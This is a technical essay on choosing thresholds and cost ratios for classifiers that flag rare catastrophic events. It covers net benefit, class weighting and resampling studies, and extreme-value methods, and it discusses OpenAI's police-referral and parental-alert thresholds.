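Once there is a ratio, net benefit puts catches and false alarms on one scale. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin defined it in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis, a method for judging medical prediction models. For n cases and a threshold probability t,

net benefit = catches / n − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) is 1 divided by the cost ratio, so it converts the number of false alarms into the number of misses that would do the same harm. A result of 80 per million means the classifier is worth as much as one that caught 80 events in a million cases and raised no false alarms. Flagging nothing scores zero, so a negative result means the classifier does more harm than good.

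For the million-case example, the net benefit per million cases is:

| Cost ratio | t | Narrow setting | Wide setting | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | −11 | −912 | −10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 80 | −2 | −900 |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 89.5 | 93 | 50 |

At a ratio of 1,000, for instance, the narrow setting's 9,999 false alarms are as bad as about ten misses, which reduces its 90 catches to a net 80. The wide setting's 99,990 false alarms are as bad as about 100 misses and outweigh its 98 catches. At a ratio of 20,000, the wide setting is better, but only by a net 3.5 catches per million.

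The table holds each setting fixed while the ratio changes. In decision curve analysis itself, the classifier's threshold changes with t, and the analyst plots the net benefit at every t that a reasonable person might choose. If one model's curve is highest across that range, people can choose that model without agreeing on an exact ratio.

Flores and colleagues use a variant that gives credit for harmless cases left alone instead of deducting points for false alarms. At a given base rate and cost ratio, the two versions differ by a constant, so they rank classifiers identically.

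### Evaluating over a range

The two models' curves often cross, and the choice between them then depends on a cost ratio that nobody knows. The base rate may be uncertain too, since hospitals and companies often test a classifier on data where real events are far more common than in use. Flores and colleagues criticise decision curve analysis for not producing a single measure when neither model is better at every cost ratio. They propose averaging performance over a stated range of base rates, with the cost ratio as an adjustable parameter.

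Their procedure begins with a lower and an upper bound for the base rate in use. For each base rate between them, the evaluator uses Bayes' theorem to convert the classifier's probabilities to what they would be at that rate, and reweights the test cases to match. The evaluator then applies the threshold set by the cost ratio, scores the resulting decisions, and averages the scores with even weight between the bounds. The result is a modified log score that concentrates on the relevant thresholds. The ordinary log score, a standard measure that heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities, averages over decisions at every possible threshold, including many that no clinician would use.

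Halving either the base rate or the cost ratio roughly doubles the likelihood ratio needed to justify flagging a case. An evaluator who is unsure of the costs can compare the classifiers at several cost ratios and see whether their ranking changes.

An average over cost ratios still depends on how the ratios are weighted. Suppose experts agree only that the cost ratio in the million-case example lies between 5,000 and 50,000. If every ratio in that range is weighted equally, the wide setting does better by 3.4 catches per million. But the same range corresponds to thresholds between about 0.02% and 0.002%, and if every threshold is weighted equally, the narrow setting does better by 1.9. Neither weighting is obviously correct, so when the better setting depends on the weighting, the evidence does not settle the choice.

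The method also assumes that real cases look the same however common they are. This is plausible for disease symptoms but much less so for fraud or attacks, where people change their behavior once they learn what gets flagged. Using a range of base rates also requires the classifier to be calibrated across the whole corresponding range of probabilities, instead of around a single threshold.

### Infinite costs, free false alarms and blame

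Treating the cost of a miss as infinite, on the grounds that no number of false alarms could outweigh a catastrophe, lowers the threshold to zero. Since almost no case has a probability of exactly zero, the classifier then flags essentially everything and no longer separates likely events from unlikely ones. In the million-case example, going from the wide setting to flagging everything catches the last two events but adds about 450,000 false alarms for each. Reviewing all million flags at five minutes each would take over 83,000 hours.

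Treating a missed event as infinitely costly also makes it impossible to compare the settings. The narrow setting misses ten events and the wide one misses two, but ten times infinity is no larger than two times infinity. Even flagging everything has an infinite expected cost if reviewers sometimes overlook a real case. The discounts in the weapon example no longer have any effect, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite. Reviewing the least suspicious flags has an infinite expected cost too, because those hours would have had some tiny chance of preventing another catastrophe if spent elsewhere.

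A very large finite cost ratio can express how much worse a catastrophe is than a false alarm and still distinguish two missed events from ten. Nobody consistently treats even human extinction as incomparable to the loss of a reviewer's afternoon. Airlines let aircraft fly with some chance of an undetected crack in the wing, because the only way to remove that chance is to keep every aircraft on the ground.

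The ratio also comes out far too high when designers leave out most of the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs $60,000 and the designers count only the $3 of reviewer time that a false alarm takes. The ratio is then 20,000, and the wide setting looks best. If the false alarm also does $27 of harm to the person flagged, the ratio falls to 2,000 and the narrow setting looks best. That harm may be a refused request, a frozen account, or a visit from the police. Reviewers also endure tedium and distress that their wages may not reflect. Lost trust is harder to price, but a teenager who hears that a chatbot informs parents may stop mentioning self-harm to it, in which case false alarms cause misses.

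A designer who includes every cost may still weight them by who gets the blame. A missed attack has named victims, and investigators may trace it to a particular decision. The 9,999 people wrongly flagged at the narrow setting do not know of one another, and many never learn why something went wrong for them. An official who answers only for publicised misses will therefore behave as if the cost ratio were far higher than it is. Before any disaster has happened, however, people may hear only about false alarms, through complaints about surveillance, and a company may then set its threshold too high. One publicised error is weak evidence about whether the threshold is right. At a cost ratio of 1,000, for example, the narrow setting is the right choice even though it misses ten events in every million cases when it works as intended.

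### Whether rarer events should cost more to miss

Nikolopoulos argues that the cost of a miss should rise as the event becomes rarer, roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the base rate. The argument starts from a real defect in several common performance measures, which contain a hidden trade-off between misses and false alarms that changes with the base rate. As events become rarer, the threshold that maximises such a measure drifts towards flagging everything or flagging nothing, so an institution that picks its threshold this way changes its policy without deciding to.

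Nikolopoulos proposes measures without this drift, and the main example is

sensitivity / (α × false alarm rate + 1 − α)

where α, between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly the institution objects to false alarms. In the million-case example, the two settings tie when α is about 0.5, and the narrow setting wins above that. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so the ranking would be the same if the event were a thousand times rarer. At one event in ten million cases, the narrow setting would raise about 111,000 false alarms per catch, and the measure would recommend it as strongly as before.

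Nikolopoulos accepts that if costs are fixed, a classifier should flag almost nothing when the event almost never happens, but argues that in many important settings costs are not fixed. A single missed event in the financial system can do exceptional damage, defaults in high-quality loan portfolios draw supervisors' attention however rare they are, and rare engineering failures often cause disproportionate losses.

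These examples support a high cost ratio, but not a particular rate at which it should rise as events become rarer. If a miss draws the same attention however rare the event is, that is a reason to hold its cost constant. Some of the cost of that attention is blame. If the cost of a miss were proportional to 1 divided by the base rate, the total expected harm from an event would stay the same however rare the event became. A bank that halved its fraud would gain nothing, because each remaining fraud would count as twice as bad.

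The rule is wrong when it is applied to the same kind of event in different populations. Suicide is about 200 times rarer in the general population than among people recently treated in hospital for self-harm, so the rule would make missing a suicide in the general population 200 times worse, although a person dies in either case.

Setting the cost of a miss in inverse proportion to an event's frequency works better when rarer events are also larger, as with earthquakes of increasing magnitude. Suppose the chance of a disaster exceeding a given size is proportional to 1 over that size. A disaster 100 times rarer is then 100 times larger, and the rule holds exactly. If the chance instead falls with the square of the size, a disaster 100 times rarer is only 10 times larger, and if it falls with the square root, the disaster is 10,000 times larger. Since this relationship differs from one hazard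 to the next, the cost of a miss should be based on the measured size of the disasters, for which rarity is at best a proxy.

Designers sometimes adopt the rule without noticing when they use balanced accuracy, a popular measure that averages sensitivity with the share of harmless cases left alone. This average gives all the real events together the same weight as all the harmless cases together. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a miss then counts as much as 9,999 false alarms. The narrow setting scores 94.5% and the wide one 94%. The scores are close because 9,999 is near 11,250, the ratio at which the two settings tie.

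### OpenAI's referrals to the police

In 2026, OpenAI had to publicly defend its threshold for reporting ChatGPT users to the police. On February 10, an attack at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people (Government of British Columbia, 2026). In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it for violating the usage policy but did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the attack, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account.

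CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) adds that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. It also reports that the authorities had been in contact with the attacker several times before the shooting and had apprehended her more than once under mental health law. OpenAI defended its decision partly by pointing to the harm false alarms can do, and warned that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026).

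Lawsuits against OpenAI go further, though the company denies their central claims. The complaints allege that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended a referral, and that company leaders overruled it (Claims Journal, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a further allegation that the global affairs team blocked the recommendation. An earlier suit alleged that OpenAI had specific knowledge that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan a mass-casualty event (Fortune, 2026). The conversations could settle much of this, but British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share them with the province, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). In October the company also challenged a provincial privacy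 commissioner's order to produce documents about the case (The Canadian Press, 2026).

According to the established facts, the classifier flagged the first account, and the people who reviewed the flag decided against a referral. A lower classifier threshold would not have changed that outcome. A lower threshold might have made a difference for the second account, but what the attacker wrote there is not public.

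According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff assess them in context. Staff dismiss some, ban some accounts, and send a small number for deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Each stage has its own threshold and its own cost of a false alarm, from a few minutes of a reviewer's time for a wrong flag to a possible visit from armed police for a wrong referral.

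OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also wrote that work with outside experts on the criteria began "several months ago", which was before the shooting, and promised further changes in response to the attack.

This shows that the referral threshold is now low enough to include that account, but not that OpenAI has changed its cost ratio. The company may have decided that a miss is worse than it had thought. It may equally have kept the ratio and concluded that people who plan violence often leave out the details, so an account like this one is more likely to be dangerous than OpenAI's reviewers had believed. O'Leary's explanation fits the second reading better, although political pressure after the shooting could also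 have raised the ratio.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the company left out. It did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many involved threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It gave no figures for earlier quarters, so nobody outside the company can tell whether referrals have risen. It also did not give the number of users or conversations behind the total. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions of users, which would put the rate at about one referral per million users in the quarter, or less.

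That rate is very weak evidence of whether the threshold is right. Suppose two companies each refer 200 people and publish that count. At the first, 150 of the 200 would have attacked someone and the company missed 20 others, so PPV is 75% and sensitivity is 88%. At the second, only four of the 200 would have attacked someone and the company missed 40 others, so PPV is 2% and sensitivity is 9%.

OpenAI says that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as support. One concerns a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in detention before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. Whether the referral was a false alarm is still disputed, and two selected cases could not establish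 a positive predictive value even if both were clear.

The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page does give a total for child exploitation reports, with 126,597 sent to the American clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. To judge the referral threshold, outsiders would need the outcomes of referrals and some follow-up of flagged accounts that reviewers chose not to refer. Without that follow-up, people discover missed threats only when an attack is serious enough for someone to check the attacker's name.

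### Two parental alerts in 450 prompts

Another of OpenAI's alerts has been criticised for almost never firing. Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, and the company may notify them of possible signs of acute distress. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, tested this feature with prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted directing the user to crisis support. In separate tests on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, conversations of up to an hour on these subjects produced no alerts. The group rated the teenagers' version of ChatGPT an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

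OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking two accounts can take several hours while it confirms the parent's identity. It says it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts. The group also found that alerts seemed to depend partly on an account's history as well as on how serious the messages were.

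Dividing 2 by 251 gives 0.8%, but this is not a reliable measure of the system's sensitivity because the psychiatrists were not judging whether to alert a parent. A message can warrant a helpline number without warranting a call to a parent, which could seriously harm a teenager whose parent is abusive. Several prompts in one conversation may also warrant only one alert. According to OpenAI's April post, human reviewers take part in these decisions, so a lack of alerts could be due to a high threshold, a strict reviewer or a link that was not yet working.

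The results are evidence against the idea that OpenAI alerts parents on slight suspicion, at least for new accounts. An hour of conversation about suicide is grounds for more than slight suspicion, and the accounts linked for over three hours weaken the company's explanation. The testers could not estimate from these results how many false alarms a lower threshold would bring, because they concentrated on sensitive subjects and most teenagers' conversations are about something else. Measuring that would require accounts with long-established links and many ordinary conversations. If the false alarm rate were one in 1,000, the testers would need several thousand harmless conversations to see more than a handful of false alarms.

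## Putting the cost ratio into training

Designers can apply a chosen cost ratio in three ways. They can train the classifier on the data as it stands and lower the threshold afterwards, penalise errors on real events more heavily during training, or change the mix of real and harmless cases in the training data. All three can in theory produce the same flags, but they have different side effects. Designers who use two of them at once can end up with a far lower threshold than they intended.

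### Threshold, weights and resampling

Lowering the threshold leaves training untouched. A cost ratio of 99, for example, calls for a threshold of 1%.

Weighting changes the loss, the number that training minimizes. Each training case adds to the loss according to how far the classifier's output is from the truth. With a weight of 99 on real events, an error on a real event adds 99 times as much as before. The classifier learns to give such cases higher scores and can keep the default threshold of 50%.

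Resampling changes the data instead. Undersampling deletes harmless cases, and oversampling duplicates real ones. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), a popular variant, creates artificial examples of real cases by interpolating between similar known ones.

Elkan proved how far resampling has to go. Suppose the learning program uses a threshold of t₀ and the designer wants its decisions to match a threshold of t. The designer should multiply the number of harmless training cases by

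t / (1 − t) × (1 − t₀) / t₀

With the default t₀ of 50% the second fraction equals 1, so a target of 1% gives a multiplier of 1/99. Applied to the million-case example, the three methods look like this:

| Method | Real cases in training | Harmless cases in training | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | 100 | 999,900 | 1% |
| Weight the loss | 100, each counted 99 times | 999,900 | 50% |
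| Undersample | 100 | 10,100 | 50% |

The remaining harmless cases must be representative of all harmless cases, so designers usually delete cases at random. Many practitioners balance the two classes instead of using the formula. In this example, balancing would leave 100 harmless cases and imply a cost ratio of 9,999, the same as balanced accuracy.

*Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) shows that the expected weighted loss on the original data equals the expected ordinary loss on data with a different base rate, so weighting and resampling are equivalent in expectation. They have the same effect as lowering the threshold only if the classifier can learn the true probabilities and has enough data to do so. If the classifier is too simple, weighting changes which errors it makes. Undersampling discards most of the data on harmless cases when real events are scarce.

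Elkan recommended training on the data as given and applying the costs when setting the decision threshold, because rebalancing hardly changes what standard Bayesian and decision tree methods learn. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, models each class separately, so rebalancing alters only its estimate of the base rate. Decision trees are an exception at the pruning stage, when the program removes branches that don't seem to improve accuracy. If real events are rare, the widely used program C4.5 often prunes the tree to a single node that labels every case harmless. The experiments Elkan cites favor little or no pruning.

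### How weights inflate probabilities

Take a large group of training cases that look identical to the classifier, and let p be the share that are real. The classifier has to give them all the same output, q. With the usual logarithmic loss and a weight of w on real events, the average loss for the group is

−w × p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when wp / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q), which rearranges to

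**q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)**

In terms of odds, the weight simply multiplies the true odds by w. With a weight of 100, the outputs become:

| True probability | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 91.7% |

The order of the cases stays the same, so the AUROC does not change. A 50% threshold on these outputs flags cases with a true probability of at least 1/101, which is correct for a cost ratio of 100. But the outputs are no longer accurate probabilities. A reviewer who sees "50%" will think the case is as likely to be real as not, when about 99 in 100 such cases are harmless.

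A worse mistake is to count the cost ratio twice. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. One team trains the classifier with a weight of 100, and another sets the threshold at 1/101 to account for the same ratio. An output of 1/101 corresponds to odds of 1 to 100, and dividing by the weight gives true odds of 1 to 10,000. The system therefore flags cases with a true risk as low as 1 in 10,001, as if a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. In the million-case example, where the base rate is one in 10,000, it would flag a case no more suspicious than average.

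This error doesn't show up in the usual measures. AUROC is unaffected, sensitivity looks excellent, and everyone expects a cautious system to have a high false alarm rate. The teams could detect the error by comparing the outputs with observed frequencies at the natural base rate. If they know the weight w, they can also recover the true probability from the output q, as q / (q + w(1 − q)).

Costs can even enter during calibration. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* gives the example of a cancer model for which understating a patient's risk is five times as costly as overstating it by the same amount. One of its methods trains the model on many random resamples of the data, ranks the resulting estimates for each patient, and picks the one about five-sixths of the way up. This estimate may suit patients who read it and decide for themselves whether to seek tests. The paper keeps the costs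 of misstating risk separate from the costs of misses and false alarms, and designers need to do the same. If they raise the probabilities because missed cancers are dangerous and then lower the threshold for the same reason, they have double-counted again.

### Tests of balanced training data

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured how much balancing the training data harms logistic regression, a simple and common risk model. They simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 predictors, and base rates of 30%, 10% or 1%. They ran each scenario 2,000 times, training models on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE.

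Their main measure was the calibration intercept, which is zero when the probabilities are right on average and negative when they are too high. At a base rate of 1%, models trained on balanced data had median intercepts of −4.5 or lower. The scale is logarithmic, so −4.5 means the stated odds were about 90 times too high. This is close to what the weighting formula predicts, since balancing a 1% base rate multiplies the odds by 99. Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03.

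Balancing the classes never raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it. With 2,500 cases and a 1% base rate, undersampling left about 25 positive and 25 negative cases for training.

The same study used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumors, 20% of which were malignant. At a 50% threshold, models trained on the original data caught about 30% of the cancers. Balancing the data raised sensitivity to roughly 70–75%, with a false alarm rate of about 25%. Lowering the threshold to 19% without balancing the data had the same effect. The balanced models also had a negative net benefit when used to select women with a risk of at least 30% for surgery, because they put so many women with a much lower true risk above that threshold.

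More flexible models might have behaved differently, so *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. It used eight kinds of model, including random forests and neural networks, and changed only the class balance of the training data. Median AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

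Those increases are large for rare outcomes. In a dataset where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling raised one model's Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Assigning everyone a 4% risk would have scored about 0.04, so the undersampled model's probabilities were much worse than that constant estimate.

The one notable exception on AUROC was predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues also tested only full balancing, and they note that milder ratios might distort probabilities less. Neither study included a base rate below 1%. The distortion should be greater for rarer events, since fully balancing a dataset with one event per 10,000 cases multiplies the odds by 9,999.

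### Whether recalibration solves the problem

Much of the harm from balancing is easy to undo. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues re-estimated only the intercept of their balanced models, the median error in nearly every scenario shrank to between −0.07 and 0.03. But oversampling and SMOTE had also made the probabilities too extreme, and shifting the intercept cannot correct that. According to Andersen and colleagues, Carriero and colleagues simulated several machine-learning methods in 2025 and also found miscalibration that standard recalibration could not fully remove.

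Even if recalibration fully corrects a model trained with SMOTE, the model may be no better than one trained without it. In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, a study of stroke patients, recalibration improved the Brier score of a SMOTE-trained model from 0.180 to 0.123. The same kind of model trained without SMOTE scored 0.122 without recalibration.

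*Imbalanced classification*, a tutorial from the software company Probabl, uses a million simulated cases, 2.5% of them positive. A model trained on the original data flagged almost nothing at the 50% threshold. Undersampling raised its sensitivity to 50%, with a PPV of 6%. After recalibration the model again flagged almost nothing, because its probabilities were correct again and few cases had a true probability above 50%. To catch more cases, the designers would still have to lower the threshold, which they could have done with the original model.

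Undersampling is useful when there are too many harmless cases to train on all of them. Designers who record the fraction of harmless cases they deleted can convert the outputs back with the odds formula. Recalibrating from outcomes is harder because it requires new real events at their natural base rate, which designers of catastrophe classifiers lack.

### Why weights can fade in neural networks

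Weighting one class heavily may end up having almost no effect on a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the networks called dogs. After enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Networks with different weights agreed on about 82% of test pictures (after a vote among nine copies of each), while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%.

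Weights matter when training involves a trade-off between errors. A straight line drawn through overlapping groups must misclassify some cases, and the weights determine which ones. A large network can usually fit every training case correctly, so its training involves no such trade-off.

The effect fades gradually because of the form of the logarithmic loss. When a network classifies a case correctly by a wide margin m, the loss is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(m − ln w)), the same as reducing the margin by ln w. For a weight of 256, that reduction is about 5.5, which is large when margins are small. But once the network has separated the classes, further training keeps widening the margins, so a fixed 5.5 matters less and less. Theorists had proved for simple linear networks that the final boundary depends only on where the training cases lie, and Xu, Ye and Ruan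 (2021) extended the formal explanation to deep models in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

Duplicating real cases fails for the same reason, because the copies lie in the same place as the originals. Byrd and Lipton confirmed that deleting cases does change the network's predictions, so the three methods are not equivalent here. They also found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting, but objected that the strength of the cost ratio would then depend on a setting chosen for other reasons. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a smaller replication, found that the effect of weighting vanished after about 230 passes, and that weighting did not correct for the imbalance in a training set with up to 16 times as many pictures of one animal as of the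 other.

Practitioners often stop training much sooner. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes to settle, although people typically train BERT on such tasks for three or four. When training stops early, the weights may still affect the classifier, but how much depends on when it stopped.

Weighting the loss can help early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without loss weights, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With loss weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Their simplified model of the network predicts the delay seen without loss weights,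 because it learns distinctions among common classes faster than those among rare classes by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance.

Weights also keep their effect when designers freeze a large network and retrain only its last layer, because that layer often cannot separate the new data. According to *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025), the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is then larger than the class ratio suggests. This goal is different from minimising cost. In the paper's idealised model, with four harmless cases for every real one and one parameter for every five training cases, the weight should be 7 rather than 4. The formula has a solution only if the layer has fewer than twice as many parameters as there are real cases. With 30 known events, that means fewer than 60 parameters, and last layers commonly have hundreds.

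Changing the threshold avoids these complications. One version used with neural networks is called logit adjustment, which *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) describes as ordinary training followed by a shift in the network's output. The designers still need to calibrate that output on held-out cases, because a network that fits its training data perfectly tends to be overconfident.

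### Costs that vary from case to case

So far every miss has carried the same weight. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, gave each case its own cost, based on how clear-cut it was. For 1.8 million online comments, they measured this by how people had voted on whether each comment was toxic. Under their formula, an error on a comment with a 10–0 vote costs about seven times as much as one on a comment with a 6–4 vote.

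One classifier got 5.3% of comments wrong but incurred only 1.8% of the maximum possible cost, because most of its errors were on comments that people also disagreed about. The gap was smaller for photographs of injured turkeys, with an error rate of 6.7% and a cost-weighted rate of 4.2%, and for wild and cultivated plants, with rates of 11.7% and 10.4%.

Using the same costs as training weights gave inconsistent results. It reduced the cost-weighted error by 14.5% for the turkeys, raised it by 6.6% for the plants, and made little difference for the comments or for a dataset on high blood pressure. It clearly helped only on artificial data where the inputs almost completely determined the cost, with an improvement of 20%. Kang and Mussmann suggest that weights help when a model can predict the cost of an error from its inputs. The plant results fit this idea, since weighting began to help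 once they retrained the whole image network instead of only its final classifier. But their evidence is thin because they did not measure how predictable the costs were.

For catastrophes, disagreement between judges is a poor measure of cost. Someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to word the request ambiguously, and missing that request could do as much harm as missing an obvious one. The cost-weighted error can also hide failures on the rare class. In the comment data it had almost no correlation (0.02) with F2, a measure that emphasises sensitivity, partly because toxic comments tended to have closer votes and therefore lower costs. Instance-level costs make more sense when they are based on the harm itself, such as the amount of a fraudulent payment.

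### What a handful of real events can prove

No choice of weights or threshold can make up for a lack of real events to test on. Suppose a classifier flags all 30 real events in a test set not used for training or setting the threshold. If its true miss rate were m, it would catch all 30 with probability (1 − m)^30. That probability falls to 5% when m is about 9.5%, so at the usual 95% confidence, the designers can say only that the miss rate is below about 9.5%.

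Certifying a miss rate below 1% would require the classifier to catch about 300 events without a miss, and certifying one below 0.1% would require about 3,000. If it missed one, the requirement for 0.1% would rise to about 4,700 events. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a random sample would need some 30 million cases to contain 3,000 real events. Even then, the guarantee would cover only future events that resemble the ones tested.

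A designer might try to avoid the problem by setting the threshold at the lowest score of any known event. With 30 known events, the next one is as likely as any of the others to have the lowest score of the 31, so it has a 1 in 31 chance, or about 3%, of being missed. Neyman–Pearson methods set a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a chosen limit with a stated confidence, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. With 30 events and a limit of 0.1%, even a threshold at the lowest known score gives only 3% confidence that the miss rate is below the limit. For higher confidence, designers must either flag everything or make assumptions about events they have never seen.

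### Extrapolating to unseen events

*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) uses assumptions from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record. Suitably rescaled extremes tend towards one of a small family of curves, much as averages of many measurements tend towards a bell curve. The lowest few scores among known events can therefore help estimate how much lower the next event's score might fall.

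For a score on which real events usually rank high, the method works as follows:

1. Test whether the lowest-scoring harmless cases fall significantly below the lowest-scoring real event. If they do not, clear nothing.
2. Take the lowest-scoring real events, about as many as the square root of the total, and measure how far they lie on average below the next one up.
3. Test whether the scores of real events seem to stop at a definite minimum or to tail off gradually. If they stop, estimate the minimum and put the threshold there.
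4. If they tail off, put the threshold below the lowest known event by a margin equal to the average distance from step 2 times −ln(1 − Q), where Q is a confidence setting such as 0.95.

With 100 real events, the method would use the ten lowest scores. If these were on average 0.4 points below the eleventh, a Q of 0.95 would give a margin of 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2 points below the lowest score on record. The method can also be used on both ends of several separate features, such as a patient's age or test results.

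The margin's reliability depends on the assumed shape of the tail. Gruffaz and colleagues assume the tails are not heavy, because heavy tails could require a margin so wide that the classifier would clear nobody. Their main theorem also fails for some common distributions, such as the log-normal, whose extremes approach the limiting curve too slowly. They acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions are hard and sometimes impossible to check, and they treat the theory as motivation for the method. The result is a reasoned guess about the miss rate, which is weaker than the certificate that 3,000 caught events would provide.

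They tested the method on four main datasets, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest. One dataset covers about 303,000 Brazilian public employees, including 428 corruption cases, so each test set had about 86 corruption cases and 60,500 harmless employees. The best version missed an average of 0.1 corruption cases per test set but cleared only 957 harmless employees, so its false alarm rate was over 98%. Without the extra margin, the method cleared 1,744 employees and missed 1.6 corruption cases.

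Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio. A random forest trained on balanced samples cleared 41,567 people in the same test but missed 26 corruption cases. The extreme-value threshold added about 1,550 false alarms for each miss it avoided relative to the forest. On credit card fraud, the threshold cleared 4,919 payments per test set with 0.2 misses, while a Neyman–Pearson method cleared 12,196 with 0.7 misses. By these rounded figures, the threshold added roughly 14,500 false alarms for each miss it avoided.

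With little data, the method did not come close to eliminating misses. In a cancer screening dataset of 117 patients, the best version missed an average of 0.3 aggressive cancers per test set, or about 1.5 across all the patients, while sparing about 37 people a biopsy. The method also needs accurate labels, because the threshold depends on the lowest-scoring real event, and a single harmless case mislabelled as real can lower it sharply. Gruffaz and colleagues tried to reduce this sensitivity by ignoring the most extreme cases, but the method then missed more events when the labels were correct.

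## How a low threshold changes the next training set

A deployed classifier helps produce the training data for its next version. Reviewers judge the cases it flags, or someone acts on them directly, for instance by phoning a patient or freezing an account. The organisation then records each case as real or harmless, and the designers add these records to the training set.

A low threshold can distort that record. Reviewers mistake some false alarms for real events, so more false alarms add more of these mistakes to the record. Nobody learns the outcomes of the cases that the classifier didn't flag. And when a response to a flag prevents the event, the record shows a real danger as a harmless case.

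### False alarms recorded as real events

Suppose that reviewers in the million-case example confirm 90% of the real events they see and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms. The two settings then produce these labels:

| | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real events confirmed | 81 | 88 |
| False alarms confirmed as real | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of positive labels that are wrong | 55% | 92% |
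| Real events that reviewers reject | 9 | 10 |
| Real events never flagged | 10 | 2 |

Moving to the wide setting adds seven correct positive labels and 900 wrong ones. The reviewers are equally accurate at both settings, but at the wide one they have ten times as many harmless cases to be wrong about. (In practice their error rate also changes with the mix of cases they see.)

Labels like these make a better classifier look worse. A perfect classifier would flag the 100 real events and nothing else. It would catch only 88 of the 1,088 events labeled under the wide setting, for an apparent sensitivity of 8%. A designer who chose classifiers by this measure would prefer one that repeats the reviewers' mistakes.

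Weighting the positives magnifies the problem. With a weight of 99, the 1,000 wrong labels count as much as 99,000 ordinary cases, and the 88 right ones as much as about 8,700. In a large group of similar flagged cases with no real events, reviewers still confirm 1%, so the odds in the record are 1 to 99. The weight raises those odds to 1 to 1, and the classifier gives the whole group an output of 50%, the default threshold. The group is flagged again in the next cycle, reviewers again confirm 1% of it, and the false alarms continue indefinitely. Lowering the threshold to 1% without weights has the same result.

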